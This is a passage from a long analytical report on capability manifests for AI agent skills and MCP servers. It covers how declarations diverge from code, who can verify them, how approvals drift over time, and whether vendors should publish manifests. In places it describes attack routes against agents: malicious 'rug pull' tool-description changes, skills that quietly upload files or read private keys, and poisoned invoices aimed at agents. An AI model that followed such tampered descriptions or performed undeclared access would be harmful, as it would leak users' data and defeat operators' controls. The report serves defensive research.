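| Meng and colleagues | Anything the skill claims to provide | A conflict, a missing feature or an undeclared behavior | 52% of ClawHub's 500 most downloaded |
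| He and colleagues | The whole SKILL.md file | Security-relevant behavior beyond the stated scope | 9.4% of 4,556 with code |

Suppose the body of a SKILL.md file tells the agent to run a shell command, but the metadata doesn't mention a shell. Wu and colleagues would treat the command as undeclared, while He and colleagues would treat it as disclosed. Treating it as disclosed is fair for human readers, since a careful person can read the whole file. But a program checking a manifest needs structured fields, so Wu and colleagues' approach is closer to what a machine-readable declaration requires. However, the 80% also includes skills that merely declared too much.

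He and colleagues also separated false descriptions from coarse ones. In another 24.3% of skills, the code was more specific than the description but stayed within its scope. For example, a skill described as producing a report might save it to a particular file.

Most mismatches are probably careless rather than malicious. Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks attribute 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The hostile share was 56% for credentials and 10% for file access. However, a set of rules and a language model assigned these labels, and the team's human validation didn't cover intent.

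### Why enforcement changes the usual mistake

If the system enforces the manifest, a developer who isn't sure whether a server needs some kind of access will usually list it, because leaving it out may break the server and an extra entry won't. If nothing enforces the manifest, the developer has little reason to list it, because leaving it out causes no visible problem and including it makes the server look riskier.

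This tendency has exceptions. Of the 250,706 mismatches that Wu and colleagues found in unenforced skill declarations, 54% were omissions and the rest were unnecessary entries, some apparently from copied templates. Skill authors also have a reason to overstate allowed-tools, because each extra tool listed removes a permission prompt.

### Whether mismatches cause harm in use

An inconsistency in a skill may never affect anyone who uses it. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills, then built 49 tasks that each depended on one of these inconsistencies. Three models attempted every task with the original skill and with a minimally repaired version.

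The repairs helped some models much more than others. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 74% of the automatic checks before the repairs and 88% after. Qwen3.6-35B rose from 71% to 79%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 87% to 89%. The models had nearly always read the skill, so the difference came from what they did after reading it. Haiku failed because it followed the faulty instruction in 30% of runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek, which often noticed the problem and worked around it.

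These results are a good argument against using the number of mismatches to measure risk. They provide much less evidence about hidden access, because the study measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether a skill leaked data. Fan and colleagues also left out most cases of undocumented capabilities, which they consider typically harmless, and only 2 of the 1,182 inconsistencies were of this kind. A model can recover from a missing feature because something visibly fails, but a script that quietly uploads a file produces no error.

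### Store privacy labels as a precedent

Apple and Google have tried self-declaration on a much larger scale with privacy labels in their app stores, which Apple introduced in 2020 and Google in 2022. Developers state in the labels what data their apps collect and why. The phone doesn't enforce the labels, so an app whose label omits location can still collect it if the user grants the location permission.

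The most direct accuracy study compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' code and behavior. According to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), it found that 67% of the labels were inconsistent and that most of the apps failed to disclose everything they collected or why they collected it. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 Android apps, 81% of which misrepresented their data practices.

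Other researchers compared labels with privacy policies, which takes less work because it requires only text. Mozilla found mismatches in almost 80% of 40 top Android apps. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) reports a figure of 40% or more for Google Play. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two documents is wrong or incomplete. But because the vendor is responsible for both, they can agree without either being true.

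Incentives explain some of the errors. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) reviews evidence that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data, and that developers who had to add a label to release an update probably under-reported. Other errors come from confusion, because developers struggled with Google's abstract definitions and had no automatic way to find out what data their apps' system functions collected. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) mentions over-reporting as well as under-reporting on Google Play, which fits confusion better than deceit.

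Error rates this high suggest that any checks the stores carry out miss most false labels. Labels may not have improved behavior either, since a comparison of 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced them found no change in data practices. Access manifests should do somewhat better, because a testing tool can more easily detect that a program opened the address book than what a company later did with the contacts.

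### Five possible verifiers

Five parties could check a manifest, and none of them is well placed in every respect.

| Verifier | What they can see | Incentive | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | All of their own code, including hosted parts | To look safe and keep users | Revising the list with each release | Leaving things out |
| Registry | The submitted package | To have a large catalog and few scandals | Investigating flagged packages | Warning about too much honest software |
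| Independent tester | The published package and some test runs | To publish striking results or sell a scanner | Expert time | Missing code that is hidden or never runs in the test |
| Operator's run-time monitor | Actions on the operator's machines and accounts | To prevent the operator's own losses | Setup, delays and reading logs | Missing what hasn't happened yet |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | To protect the public | Investigators' time | Acting late and on few cases |

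Developers can check their own tools' declarations most easily, but many don't seem to look at what they publish. Shi and colleagues suggest that some tools lack descriptions because a Python toolkit takes the description from a comment in the code, and developers who omit the comment may not realize this. They recommend that developers revise the description whenever they change the code, and disclose any data the tool sends out.

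Registries can refuse to list software that fails a check, but some don't check. When Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected skills in December 2025, neither of the two marketplaces they used required a security review. (The documentation for one of them, skillsmp, now describes automatic scanning.)

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compares the results of ClawHub's three scanners on 67,453 skills. Only 468 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one scanner. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in bundled files, whereas SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive access.

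A language model combined the three results into a verdict for each skill, rating 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious. A registry is unlikely to have people investigate that many. The error rate is also unknown, because Koc and colleagues haven't released human labels to compare with the verdicts. They work at the OpenClaw Foundation, which owns the registry, and at NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

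A security scan is also a poor test of whether a declaration is true, because a dangerous tool may have an accurate description. Shi and colleagues ran four existing scanners on 197 tools whose descriptions didn't match their code, and the best scanner flagged only 50.

Independent testers can compare declarations with code. The checker that Meng and colleagues built had 87% precision and 89% recall when deciding whether a skill contained any inconsistency, but it was much worse at identifying the particular fault. Of its 858 findings, 580 were valid, and they covered 257 of the 442 inconsistencies that human reviewers had marked. A registry could use this checker to choose packages for review, but someone should confirm its findings before they are sent to developers. The checker can also return "unknown" when the evidence is incomplete, which is better than treating a failure to find something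 as proof of its absence.

A checker's accuracy in one study may not carry over to another. A study by He and colleagues reported 96.5% recall for their checker, but an adapted version had under 1% recall when Meng and colleagues tried it on popular ClawHub skills. The main reason is probably that the checker looks for undeclared security behavior, whereas most faults in the second study were missing features or contradictions.

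Testers can also run the software, but a test run covers only some of what it can do. Pandey and colleagues found signs of shell access in the files of half the skills they studied, but only about one in twelve used a shell in the sandbox. Some skills included setup scripts that alter the agent's persistent configuration, but the sandbox never ran them because the skills' instructions didn't mention them. Reading the code can reveal such scripts, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their code analysis misses disguised programs and doesn't record where data goes.

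Computing needs are modest, as with AgentBound's manifest generator, but human review takes a lot of work. Meng and colleagues needed two reviewers for each of 633 skills and a third to settle disagreements. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an outside check also adds another party that users have to trust.

The operator has the strongest incentive to check a declaration, because they suffer if it is false. A run-time monitor can find undeclared access when the software uses it. Among skills with declarations, Pandey and colleagues recorded 91 that used at least one capability the declaration could have listed, and 54 of those used at least one that it left out.

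However, a log doesn't always show which component was responsible for an action. In Pandey and colleagues' control runs, the agent used a shell and read environment variables every time, so neither action could be attributed to a skill. Running each MCP server in its own container, as AgentBound does, mostly avoids this problem.

A regulator might be able to demand a vendor's internal code and logs, which the other outside verifiers can't. It could begin by looking for conflicts between the vendor's public statements, as Mozilla did with privacy labels, but it would need technical evidence to find out which statement was false. It would probably examine only a few vendors, often after something had gone wrong.

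For software that runs on the operator's own machines, the best approach is probably to treat the author's list as a draft, have someone else compare it with the code, and block anything not on the final list. The blocking still works if the first two steps miss something.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not what the program does. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The user's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the matching public key.

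Suppose a fetch server's manifest lists only network access, but its code also copies the user's private keys, and the vendor signs both. Every signature check will succeed because the user has received exactly what the vendor released, but the manifest will still be false. A signature also wouldn't have exposed the attackers who hijacked Cyberhaven's extension if they could have signed as the company.

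An attestation is a signed statement about something else, such as an assessor's statement that a particular version of a skill stays within its manifest. The signature proves that the assessor made the statement, but its truth depends on how well the assessor examined the skill. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes recording the evidence as one of four levels:

| Level | Evidence that the skill stays within its manifest |
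|---|---|
| Unverified | None |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for it |
| Tested | The skill has also passed adversarial tests |
| Formal | A program can check a mathematical proof |

The level affects how often the agent has to ask for approval. A tested skill could take irreversible actions without asking if its manifest listed them, so a mistaken attestation could do more damage than having no attestation.

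The proposal described the formal level as aspirational, and a companion paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), sets out possible methods. Formal verification is difficult partly because a model may act differently each time it reads the same skill text, so a proof must first define the skill's "behavior".

Signatures are still useful because they let users hold a named party responsible and confirm that an assessor examined the same files they are about to install. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could list a skill's capabilities and sign the list for that exact version, so a later version would need a new assessment. ClawHub's plans include signing, but it wasn't in place when Koc and colleagues described those plans.

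### Why hosted agents are hard to check

Users can't inspect the code of a hosted agent or remote MCP server, because it runs on the vendor's machines and they see only its answers. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. The census recorded the tools' hints without calling the tools. Of these tools, 26.0% had no hints, and 39.9% had the same combination of hints, which included read-only and non-destructive. The census can't show how many of the hints are true, because comparing them with the tools' behavior would require access to the tools' code.

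Publishing the code would only partly help, because an outsider can't easily confirm that the vendor's server is running the published version. The vendor can also change the code on the server at any time without sending the user a new package.

Testers can still gather some evidence from outside the service. For example, a tester could connect the invented sales-report service to a test account and check the account's log, which might show that the service only read reports, as its vendor had declared. The operator could also supply a key that permits only reading, so the service couldn't delete a report even if its declaration were false.

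But neither the log nor the key would show whether the vendor kept a copy of the reports or passed them to another company. The user can only trust what the vendor says about that, as with a privacy label.

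## How manifests go out of date

Drift is any mismatch between a declaration and what it describes that develops after a user approves the declaration. It doesn't include declarations that were false from the start. Most drift probably comes from ordinary maintenance, such as adding features, rewriting documentation or changing hosting companies, but an attacker can make the same kinds of change. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for software that inspects traffic between agents and MCP servers, uses the term "rug pull" for a silent change that makes a previously safe tool's description or schema malicious.

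### Five kinds of drift

Suppose a user has approved the file server and the fetch server for the agent that documents a repository. Any of these changes could make the approval out of date:

| Kind of drift | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Declared access grows | A new version of the fetch server also lists reading environment variables | The manifest asks for more than the user approved |
| The text changes | The developer rewrites the fetch tool's description so that it recommends a particular site | The listed access is the same, but the agent uses it differently |
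| The code or remote host changes | A new version of the fetch server reads the user's private keys, and its manifest still lists only network access | The manifest looks the same but is now false |
| The surrounding tools change | The user adds a server that sends email | Both old manifests are still true, but private files have a new way out |
| The model is replaced | The operator switches to a more capable model | Every manifest is still true, but the agent can do more with the same access |

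When the surrounding tools or the model change, the user's decision goes out of date, because the user made it with other tools or a weaker model in mind. Neither change makes any line of a manifest false, so an operator who only watches manifests for changes will miss both.

### Permission growth in Android apps

The longest record of manifests declaring more over time comes from phones. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared the manifests in 19.3 million Android app files from 2013 to 2025. Of the 2.24 million apps with more than one version, 381,026 (17%) had added at least one sensitive permission that Android can grant without asking the user.

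Android normally asks the user before it grants an app a new sensitive permission, but not if the user has already granted the app another permission in the same group. For example, a login app might have permission to read text messages so that it can find security codes. If an update adds permission to send texts, Android grants that without asking, and the app could then run up charges on premium-rate numbers. Researchers built test apps for nine permission groups and confirmed that Android 16 still works this way, with no dialog and only one switch in Settings for the whole group. Google justifies the design as a way to limit prompt fatigue.

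The 17% figure probably overstates how often users are affected today. A manifest shows that an app had already requested something from the group, but not whether a particular user had agreed to it. For 23% of the expanding apps, the two versions came from different app stores, so some of the apparent growth may be regional variation. The practice has also become much rarer, falling from about 22,000 apps a year around 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. The yearly counts add up to less than 381,026, so they presumably cover only part of the sample. More than 98% of the expanding apps fell below the study's main threshold for malware.

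Most app updates leave permissions unchanged. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) tracked the store for 20 months and found that in an average quarter, 13.2% of updated apps added sensitive permissions and 7.9% removed some. But 86% of apps received no update between one snapshot and the next, so fewer than 2% of all apps gained a sensitive permission in a typical quarter. The rate among updated apps is about seven times the rate among all apps, and the figures for MCP servers are easy to misread if it isn't clear whether they cover updated servers or all servers.

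### Two counts of changes in the MCP Registry

Kraishan compared successive versions of the entries in the official MCP Registry, looking at each server's description, packages and remote address. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

- 51.1% had changed at least one of the three fields.
- 40.6% had made at least one "silent" change, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination changed.
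- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved their remote address to a different host and kept the same registry name.

Silent changes are usually less serious than the term suggests. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten their descriptions. Kraishan also believes most of the 370 moves "are surely routine migrations", and the census found no evidence that any were hostile.

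Moves to a new host deserve more attention than rewritten descriptions, because the new host receives the user's data and often the user's key. Neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a change of hosting company from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify the client of either. Kraishan recommends that a change of host require new consent. Until the registry supports this, a client can store the host it first connected to and warn the user if the host changes.

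In Kraishan's code scan, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. The scan produced many false alarms, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. A history of silent changes might still help an operator decide which servers to inspect first.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from April to July 2026. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Over the whole period, 75.2% of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

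Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers had changed and Bharti found that 25% had, but the two percentages have different denominators. Kraishan's leaves out the 12,743 servers that had published only one version and so had nothing to compare. With those included, the 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the registry. In Bharti's panel, 4,652 of 18,748 servers changed.

The two studies' results match partly by coincidence. Kraishan's data cover eleven months but only three fields, whereas Bharti's cover three months and count a change to any part of an entry, apparently including its version number. Both studies still support the conclusion that most entries are stable and a minority change often.

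Kraishan and Bharti both found that new servers change the most. Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's census, the median time to the first change was zero days. Bharti followed one group of new servers and recorded 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in their first week, compared with 6.9 in their tenth. Many early changes are presumably corrections to a new listing. Even so, an operator's review is most likely to go out of date if it is done on the day the server appears.

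Neither study measured changes in access. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters and holds no tool definitions, so a developer could add a tool that deletes files without changing the server's description. Bharti warns against treating the 75% of servers that did not change as safe to leave unchecked.

### Why compounding a daily rate goes wrong

Someone who has checked a registry may want to know how long the results will last. Bharti's median daily rate of change was 1.465%, and it's tempting to compound it. If every entry had the same independent chance of changing each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

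1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358, or 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%, a third of the prediction. The gap grows with time. After 89 days the formula predicts 73.1%, but the measured share was 19.1%, based on a small, overlapping set of early observations.

The formula assumes that a server that has never changed is as likely to change today as one that changed yesterday. In a registry of 100 servers where one changes every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1%. The formula therefore predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. Changes in the MCP Registry are also concentrated, though less extremely. Its 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers, and 350 of those changed at least ten times.

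The compounded figure implies that half of the entries would be out of date after about 47 days. According to the measured figures, a typical server's entries stay current for longer than that, but busy servers can change several times before anyone looks at them again.

### Tools that changed behind a fixed version

A tool can also behave differently while its entry and version number stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 read-only tools on 16 real MCP servers. They fixed each server at an exact version and sent the same requests eleven more times over 77 days. Seven tools eventually gave responses that differed from the originals by more than their normal variation.

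Three of the seven tools report the weather, so their answers should change. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted steadily until they reached the maximum on the researchers' scale of difference on day 55. Its version number never changed, and two other tools on the same server gave the same answers throughout. The researchers attribute the drift to the online service that the tool queries.

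The remaining three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers' development kit accepts a wide range of releases of a validation library, and reinstalling apparently fetched a different one. The wording of the tools' error messages then changed.

The researchers did not count another change, which happened on their own computer. After they renamed something on it, a file server's configured path became a link, and the server began to list the link's target as a second allowed folder. The target was probably the same folder under another name, but a link to a different folder could have widened the server's access without anyone editing the server or its manifest.

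The researchers found no evidence of malice. They chose servers with reputable publishers, so 7 in 59 isn't an estimate for the whole registry. They also compared only responses, so the figure doesn't show how often a tool's access changes. The experiment does show that a tool's behavior can change while its version number stays the same.

### When the other tools or the model change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to tools affect the agents that use them. They examined 515 servers with public version histories and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the initial tools by the latest version. They also tested remote servers from a separate catalog every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, which shows that a service can stop working while it is still listed.

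In the benchmark, a language model imitated developers by editing 123 servers over five rounds. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and edited servers, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average score fell by 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 14.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only 5%.

In one case, a small change in the wording of a tool's description lowered an agent's score. The agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai with a ticket tool that accepted a station's name or its code. With the original description, it searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. The edit added price filters and a note that another tool could supply the codes, but the ticket tool still did the same job with the same access. With the edited description, the agent looked up the codes first, searched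 between only two stations and scored 5.

Among the edits, adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, compared with 0.13 for removing one. Some of the edits that added a tool also changed existing ones, so the 0.96 figure doesn't isolate the effect of the addition. Still, it suggests that an agent's use of one tool depends partly on which others are available, which a manifest for a single server can't describe.

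The drop in scores isn't good evidence that servers get worse with age. Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete with the original tools, so almost any change would tend to lower the scores. Three leading models also scored 4% to 12% lower when the researchers ran them on real older versions of some servers. The benchmark measures success at harmless tasks, which a security problem might not affect.

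In the same results, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 raised the score from 5.24 to 7.23 on the original servers and tasks, with exactly the same tools. An operator who approved those tools for GPT-4o assessed the risks of an agent that did many of the tasks badly.

### What each control catches

An operator could use six controls to detect that an approval is out of date. The table lists each control as it would apply to a single server, which is how they are usually described.

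| Control | Declared access grows | Text changes | Code or host changes | Surrounding tools change | Model is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Yes | Yes | Only in the files or addresses that the hash covers | No | No |
| Re-consent on added access | Yes, unless the platform treats the addition as already approved | No | No | No | No |
| Versioned tool definitions | Yes, if the definition lists access | Yes | No | No | No |
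| Periodic re-checking | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Sometimes, if the check covers code and hosts | No | No |
| Expiry dates | Only after the date passes | Only after the date passes | Only after the date passes, and if the new check covers code and hosts | No | No |
| Behavioral probes | No | No | Only if a probe triggers a visible difference | No | No |

**Content hashes.** A client can check a tool against the approved version using a content hash, the kind of fingerprint that signatures rely on. Microsoft's gateway similarly raises a "drift alert" when a tool's schema differs from a stored copy. A proposal to make MCP servers publish a hash for every tool was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026).

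A hash changes after trivial edits as well as important ones. Bharti's first comparison wrongly marked 34 entries as out of date because the original software had removed stray spaces before hashing and the new check hadn't. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has servers return their tools in a consistent order, which should prevent some similar false alarms. A hash of a local package doesn't cover libraries the installer fetches separately, as the three reinstalled tools show. A user also can't hash the code on somebody else's machine.

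Chrome and Docker's sandbox kits both ask for consent again when an update requests more access, within the limits of their rules. This need not produce many prompts. Akanji and colleagues installed a program on one phone with 214 apps to report each permission that Android had added silently, and it produced 23 notices in 96 days. One phone is a tiny sample, but a notice about every four days is a small burden compared with a coding agent's approval prompts.

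**Versioned tool definitions.** If every change to a tool's description or arguments gets a new version number, a client can keep using the approved version or show the user what changed. In *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools*, GitLab planned to support only the current and previous versions of its own tools, so an approval would last for two releases at most. Clients also depend on the vendor to update the version number, and a change to a tool's code that leaves its definition alone would not require a new one.

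Bharti estimates that re-checking all of the roughly 19,000 registry entries would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or about 630 a day if done monthly. Checking a description only when its hash changes would take about 39 a day.

Bharti found that re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had an earlier description change to rank by, and about half of all description changes came from servers too new to have a history. Bharti therefore recommends using hashes for immediate checks and regularly checking the whole registry as a backup.

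An expiry date forces a new check after a fixed time, whether or not anything has changed, so it's a poor guide to what has gone stale. Bharti's scanner had stored 18,543 verdicts on server descriptions, and 747 of them referred to text that was no longer in the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date. About half had been out of date from the moment the scanner issued them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry.

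MCP now has a field that tells a client how long to treat a tool list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) names the field `ttlMs` and specifies its value in milliseconds. McCaffrey calls the value "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee", and a server may change its tools sooner. When the time runs out, the client fetches the list again the next time it needs it, but the specification doesn't require the user to approve the new list. Because the field keeps the client's copy current, a malicious new description could reach the agent sooner.

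ProbeID probes a tool's behavior by sending it test requests and comparing its answers with recorded ones. Chen and colleagues applied one fixed version of this check to their 77-day data, and it rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded request each, too few for the check to reject anything.

In another test, an agent worked on 16 tasks with some of its tools replaced by altered copies. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the alteration. A full check took up to 512 requests per tool, and a legitimate update that changes a tool's answers may fail the check until someone records the new answers.

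The bigger weakness for a manifest is that probes check only what a tool returns. A tool that gives the right answer but also sends the user's messages to a stranger will pass every time. None of the six controls reliably detects this if the tool runs on a remote server. If the tool runs on the operator's own machine, a container such as AgentBox can still block the transfer.

None of the controls detects a change in the model or the surrounding tools, because each monitors only the server it applies to. An operator could cover such changes by recording the whole setup at approval, including the model's name, every server and what each server is allowed to access, and reviewing it when any part changes. Detecting a change should be easy, since the operator usually makes it, although a hosted model could change without getting a new name. Deciding how to respond is harder, because every manifest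 may be unchanged since the operator approved it.

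## Whether vendors should publish what their agents need

A manifest can be false on the day a vendor publishes it and out of date a month later, but publishing one might still be better than publishing nothing. The case for publication has four premises:

1. Buyers can't currently see what access an agent needs.
2. With a shared vocabulary, buyers could compare agents and let software check them.
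3. Vendors can make their declarations accurate enough to rely on.
4. The gains exceed the costs.

The first premise holds up fairly well, at least for small buyers. The other three depend a lot on who enforces the manifest and whether publication is voluntary, a condition of sale or a legal duty.

### What buyers can see now

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, use "capability opacity" to mean the lack of a structured account of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, provide the best evidence that this problem exists. They looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found none for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Developers had documented a sandbox or virtual machine for only 9 of the agents. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their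 entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

Buyers may still be able to find out what an empty field leaves out. A large company can question a vendor before signing a contract, and anyone can read the code of an open-source agent. Dutta and Moharir filled in their own detailed form for 13 open-source agents, and the forms were on average more than three-quarters complete for each type of agent. The information about those agents exists, but buyers have to collect it themselves. However, 23 of the 30 agents in the index are fully closed source. A two-person firm choosing among them has neither the code nor much bargaining power, so the premise that buyers have no way to find out is true for that firm.

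### Comparing agents automatically

Buyers could use comparable manifests to check agents against guidance such as that published by Spain's data protection authority in February 2026. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the authority advises that a human should oversee any agent that processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes autonomous action affecting individuals.

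A shop might be choosing between two agents for customer email. Both manifests list reading the inbox, which holds sensitive data and text from strangers. One also lists saving drafts, and the other lists sending messages. A program could flag the one that sends messages as needing human approval, and repeat the check after every update. Without manifests, someone at the shop would have to work this out from two sets of documentation.

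Dutta and Moharir built software that does something similar. Their format, AgentRiskBOM, records an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval steps and logs. They made 33 changes to the files for the 13 agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and the software identified all of them. Every change was to a field that the software compares, which makes the result less impressive, but it still shows that checking is easy once the information has a fixed form.

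Rating the agents is harder. Two scoring formulas ranked the 13 agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73), but their labels for each agent, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", matched only 46% of the time. Buyers could use a shared format to find differences between agents, but they shouldn't rely on a single risk score yet.

Buyers also want to know more than what an agent can access. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) proposes declarations of which uses of an agent are supported by evidence, and notes that existing manifests have no field for this. The shop could learn from a manifest that an agent sends email, but not whether it gives customers correct answers.

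### Rival formats and early lock-in

A vocabulary helps buyers compare only if most vendors use it, and the number of candidates is growing. Besides AgentManifest, SkillGuard and Docker's sandbox kits, researchers proposed at least three kinds of "bill of materials" for agents in 2026, including AgentRiskBOM. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another, which has a permissions field for each MCP server but no working tools yet. A third, in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), puts a skill's declared permissions into CycloneDX, an existing format for listing software components, so companies could read them with tools they already have.

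Software can convert one format into another, but the conversion loses some detail. The survey's sample entry includes the permission `read:/data`, which covers one folder. AgentManifest would normally record this as a general permission to read files, and nobody could recover the folder from that version. A buyer comparing two agents' converted files would see that both agents read files, but not that one reads only a single folder.

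If vendors settle on one format too early, they may be stuck with its omissions. Android is mildly reassuring, because Google added a separate permission for background location more than ten years after the first Android phones and kept the same manifest file. Docker gives each type of request its own version number, which should also make changes easier. Lock-in would be more serious if a law named a particular format, since legislators revise laws much more slowly than developers revise a schema.

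### False assurance and over-declaration

Accuracy is the weakest premise, because existing declarations are often wrong and a false one may give buyers more confidence than they should have.

Dutta and Moharir concede that incomplete declarations can obscure risk, but argue that a written declaration still gives reviewers something concrete to validate, while monitoring and other controls provide the assurance. This is a good argument for a company that has reviewers, but it doesn't help someone who sees an official-looking list in a registry and can't check it. A registry that displays manifests should therefore also show whether anything enforces them and who, if anyone, has compared them with the code.

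Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify an agent's authority in advance, but they suggest that MCP could in principle be a place to standardize capability declarations. These positions are compatible if a manifest only sets an upper limit on the agent's authority.

Vendors might also list too much to avoid blame. If customers can sue over a missing entry but not over an unnecessary one, a cautious lawyer will want the manifest to list everything.

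Competition might push vendors to declare less if buyers' software favored agents with shorter lists. But Android apps declared more permissions than they needed even when users could see the whole list before installing them. A company that blocks every agent requesting unrestricted network access would put much more pressure on vendors than phone users did. Requiring a reason for each entry would also help, since a reviewer can question a reason like "we might need it later".

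### Attackers, trade secrets and small developers

A public manifest could help attackers choose their targets. If one accounting agent lists credentials for a payroll service and its competitor doesn't, an attacker knows whose customers to send poisoned invoices to. If anyone can download the software, though, attackers can already get this information from the package, and they can probably read it better than most buyers can. Hosted agents are a harder case because outsiders can't inspect them, and a detailed manifest might reveal the names of internal servers. Their vendors could publish the kinds of access the agents need and share the exact hosts only with customers.

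Vendors can also publish manifests without disclosing trade secrets. Dutta and Moharir argue that a format requiring vendors to disclose proprietary prompts or raw credentials would fail in practice. Their format instead includes a fingerprint of the prompt and the scope of each credential, and lets vendors mark fields as unknown. A vendor could misuse that option to avoid disclosing anything awkward, so a buyer's software should treat "unknown" as unrestricted access.

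The burden on small developers looks modest for a single tool. AgentBound reports that generating a manifest costs under 20 cents in model fees, and writing one by hand takes about 20 minutes. A developer who did this for every release would spend a few hours a year on it.

A legal duty to publish a manifest would add costs beyond writing the file, such as legal advice on whether the law applies. A large vendor can spread these costs over millions of users, but a hobbyist who maintains a free MCP server may take it down rather than pay them.

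### Who should declare what

Staufer and colleagues found that most developers control only part of the agent that a customer ends up using. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which its customers will use them, and the customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Nobody could write a complete manifest for such an agent alone, but each party in the chain could declare a part of it:

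| Party | What it can declare | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model can call outside software | Which tools an agent will have |
| Agent vendor | The access that built-in tools and services need | Which folders, accounts and extra servers the customer will connect |
| Tool author | The tool's own access | Which other tools will run beside it |
| Operator | The full set of tools and grants | What happens inside hosted tools |

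For the agent that documents a repository, the developers of the file server and the fetch server would each publish a manifest. The agent's vendor would declare any built-in shell and the address of the model service, and the operator would add the source folder and the documentation site.

Tool authors and agent vendors have the best reasons to publish, because buyers choose among their products. An operator also needs a combined list, but publishing it would mostly describe the operator's own systems to strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the operator as the party that selects tools, sets policies and supplies credentials. A company that offers its agent to the public is both an operator and a vendor, so it should publish at least the access that affects its users. The model developer has the least to declare about access.

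When several agents work in a pipeline, joining their declarations into one list may miss risks that come from the combination. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* leaves open how to read the declarations together.

### What happened with software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, such as its libraries. Governments have promoted SBOMs for several years, so they are the nearest precedent for a capability manifest.

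In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which began a push for companies that sell software to the US government to provide SBOMs. The guidance that followed let agencies demand an SBOM but didn't make every supplier provide one. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency. By contrast, since 2023 Congress has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM when they apply for approval.

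The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products. From December 11, 2027, its first annex (reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu) requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in "a commonly used and machine-readable format". The Act doesn't name the format, which avoids some of the lock-in problem.

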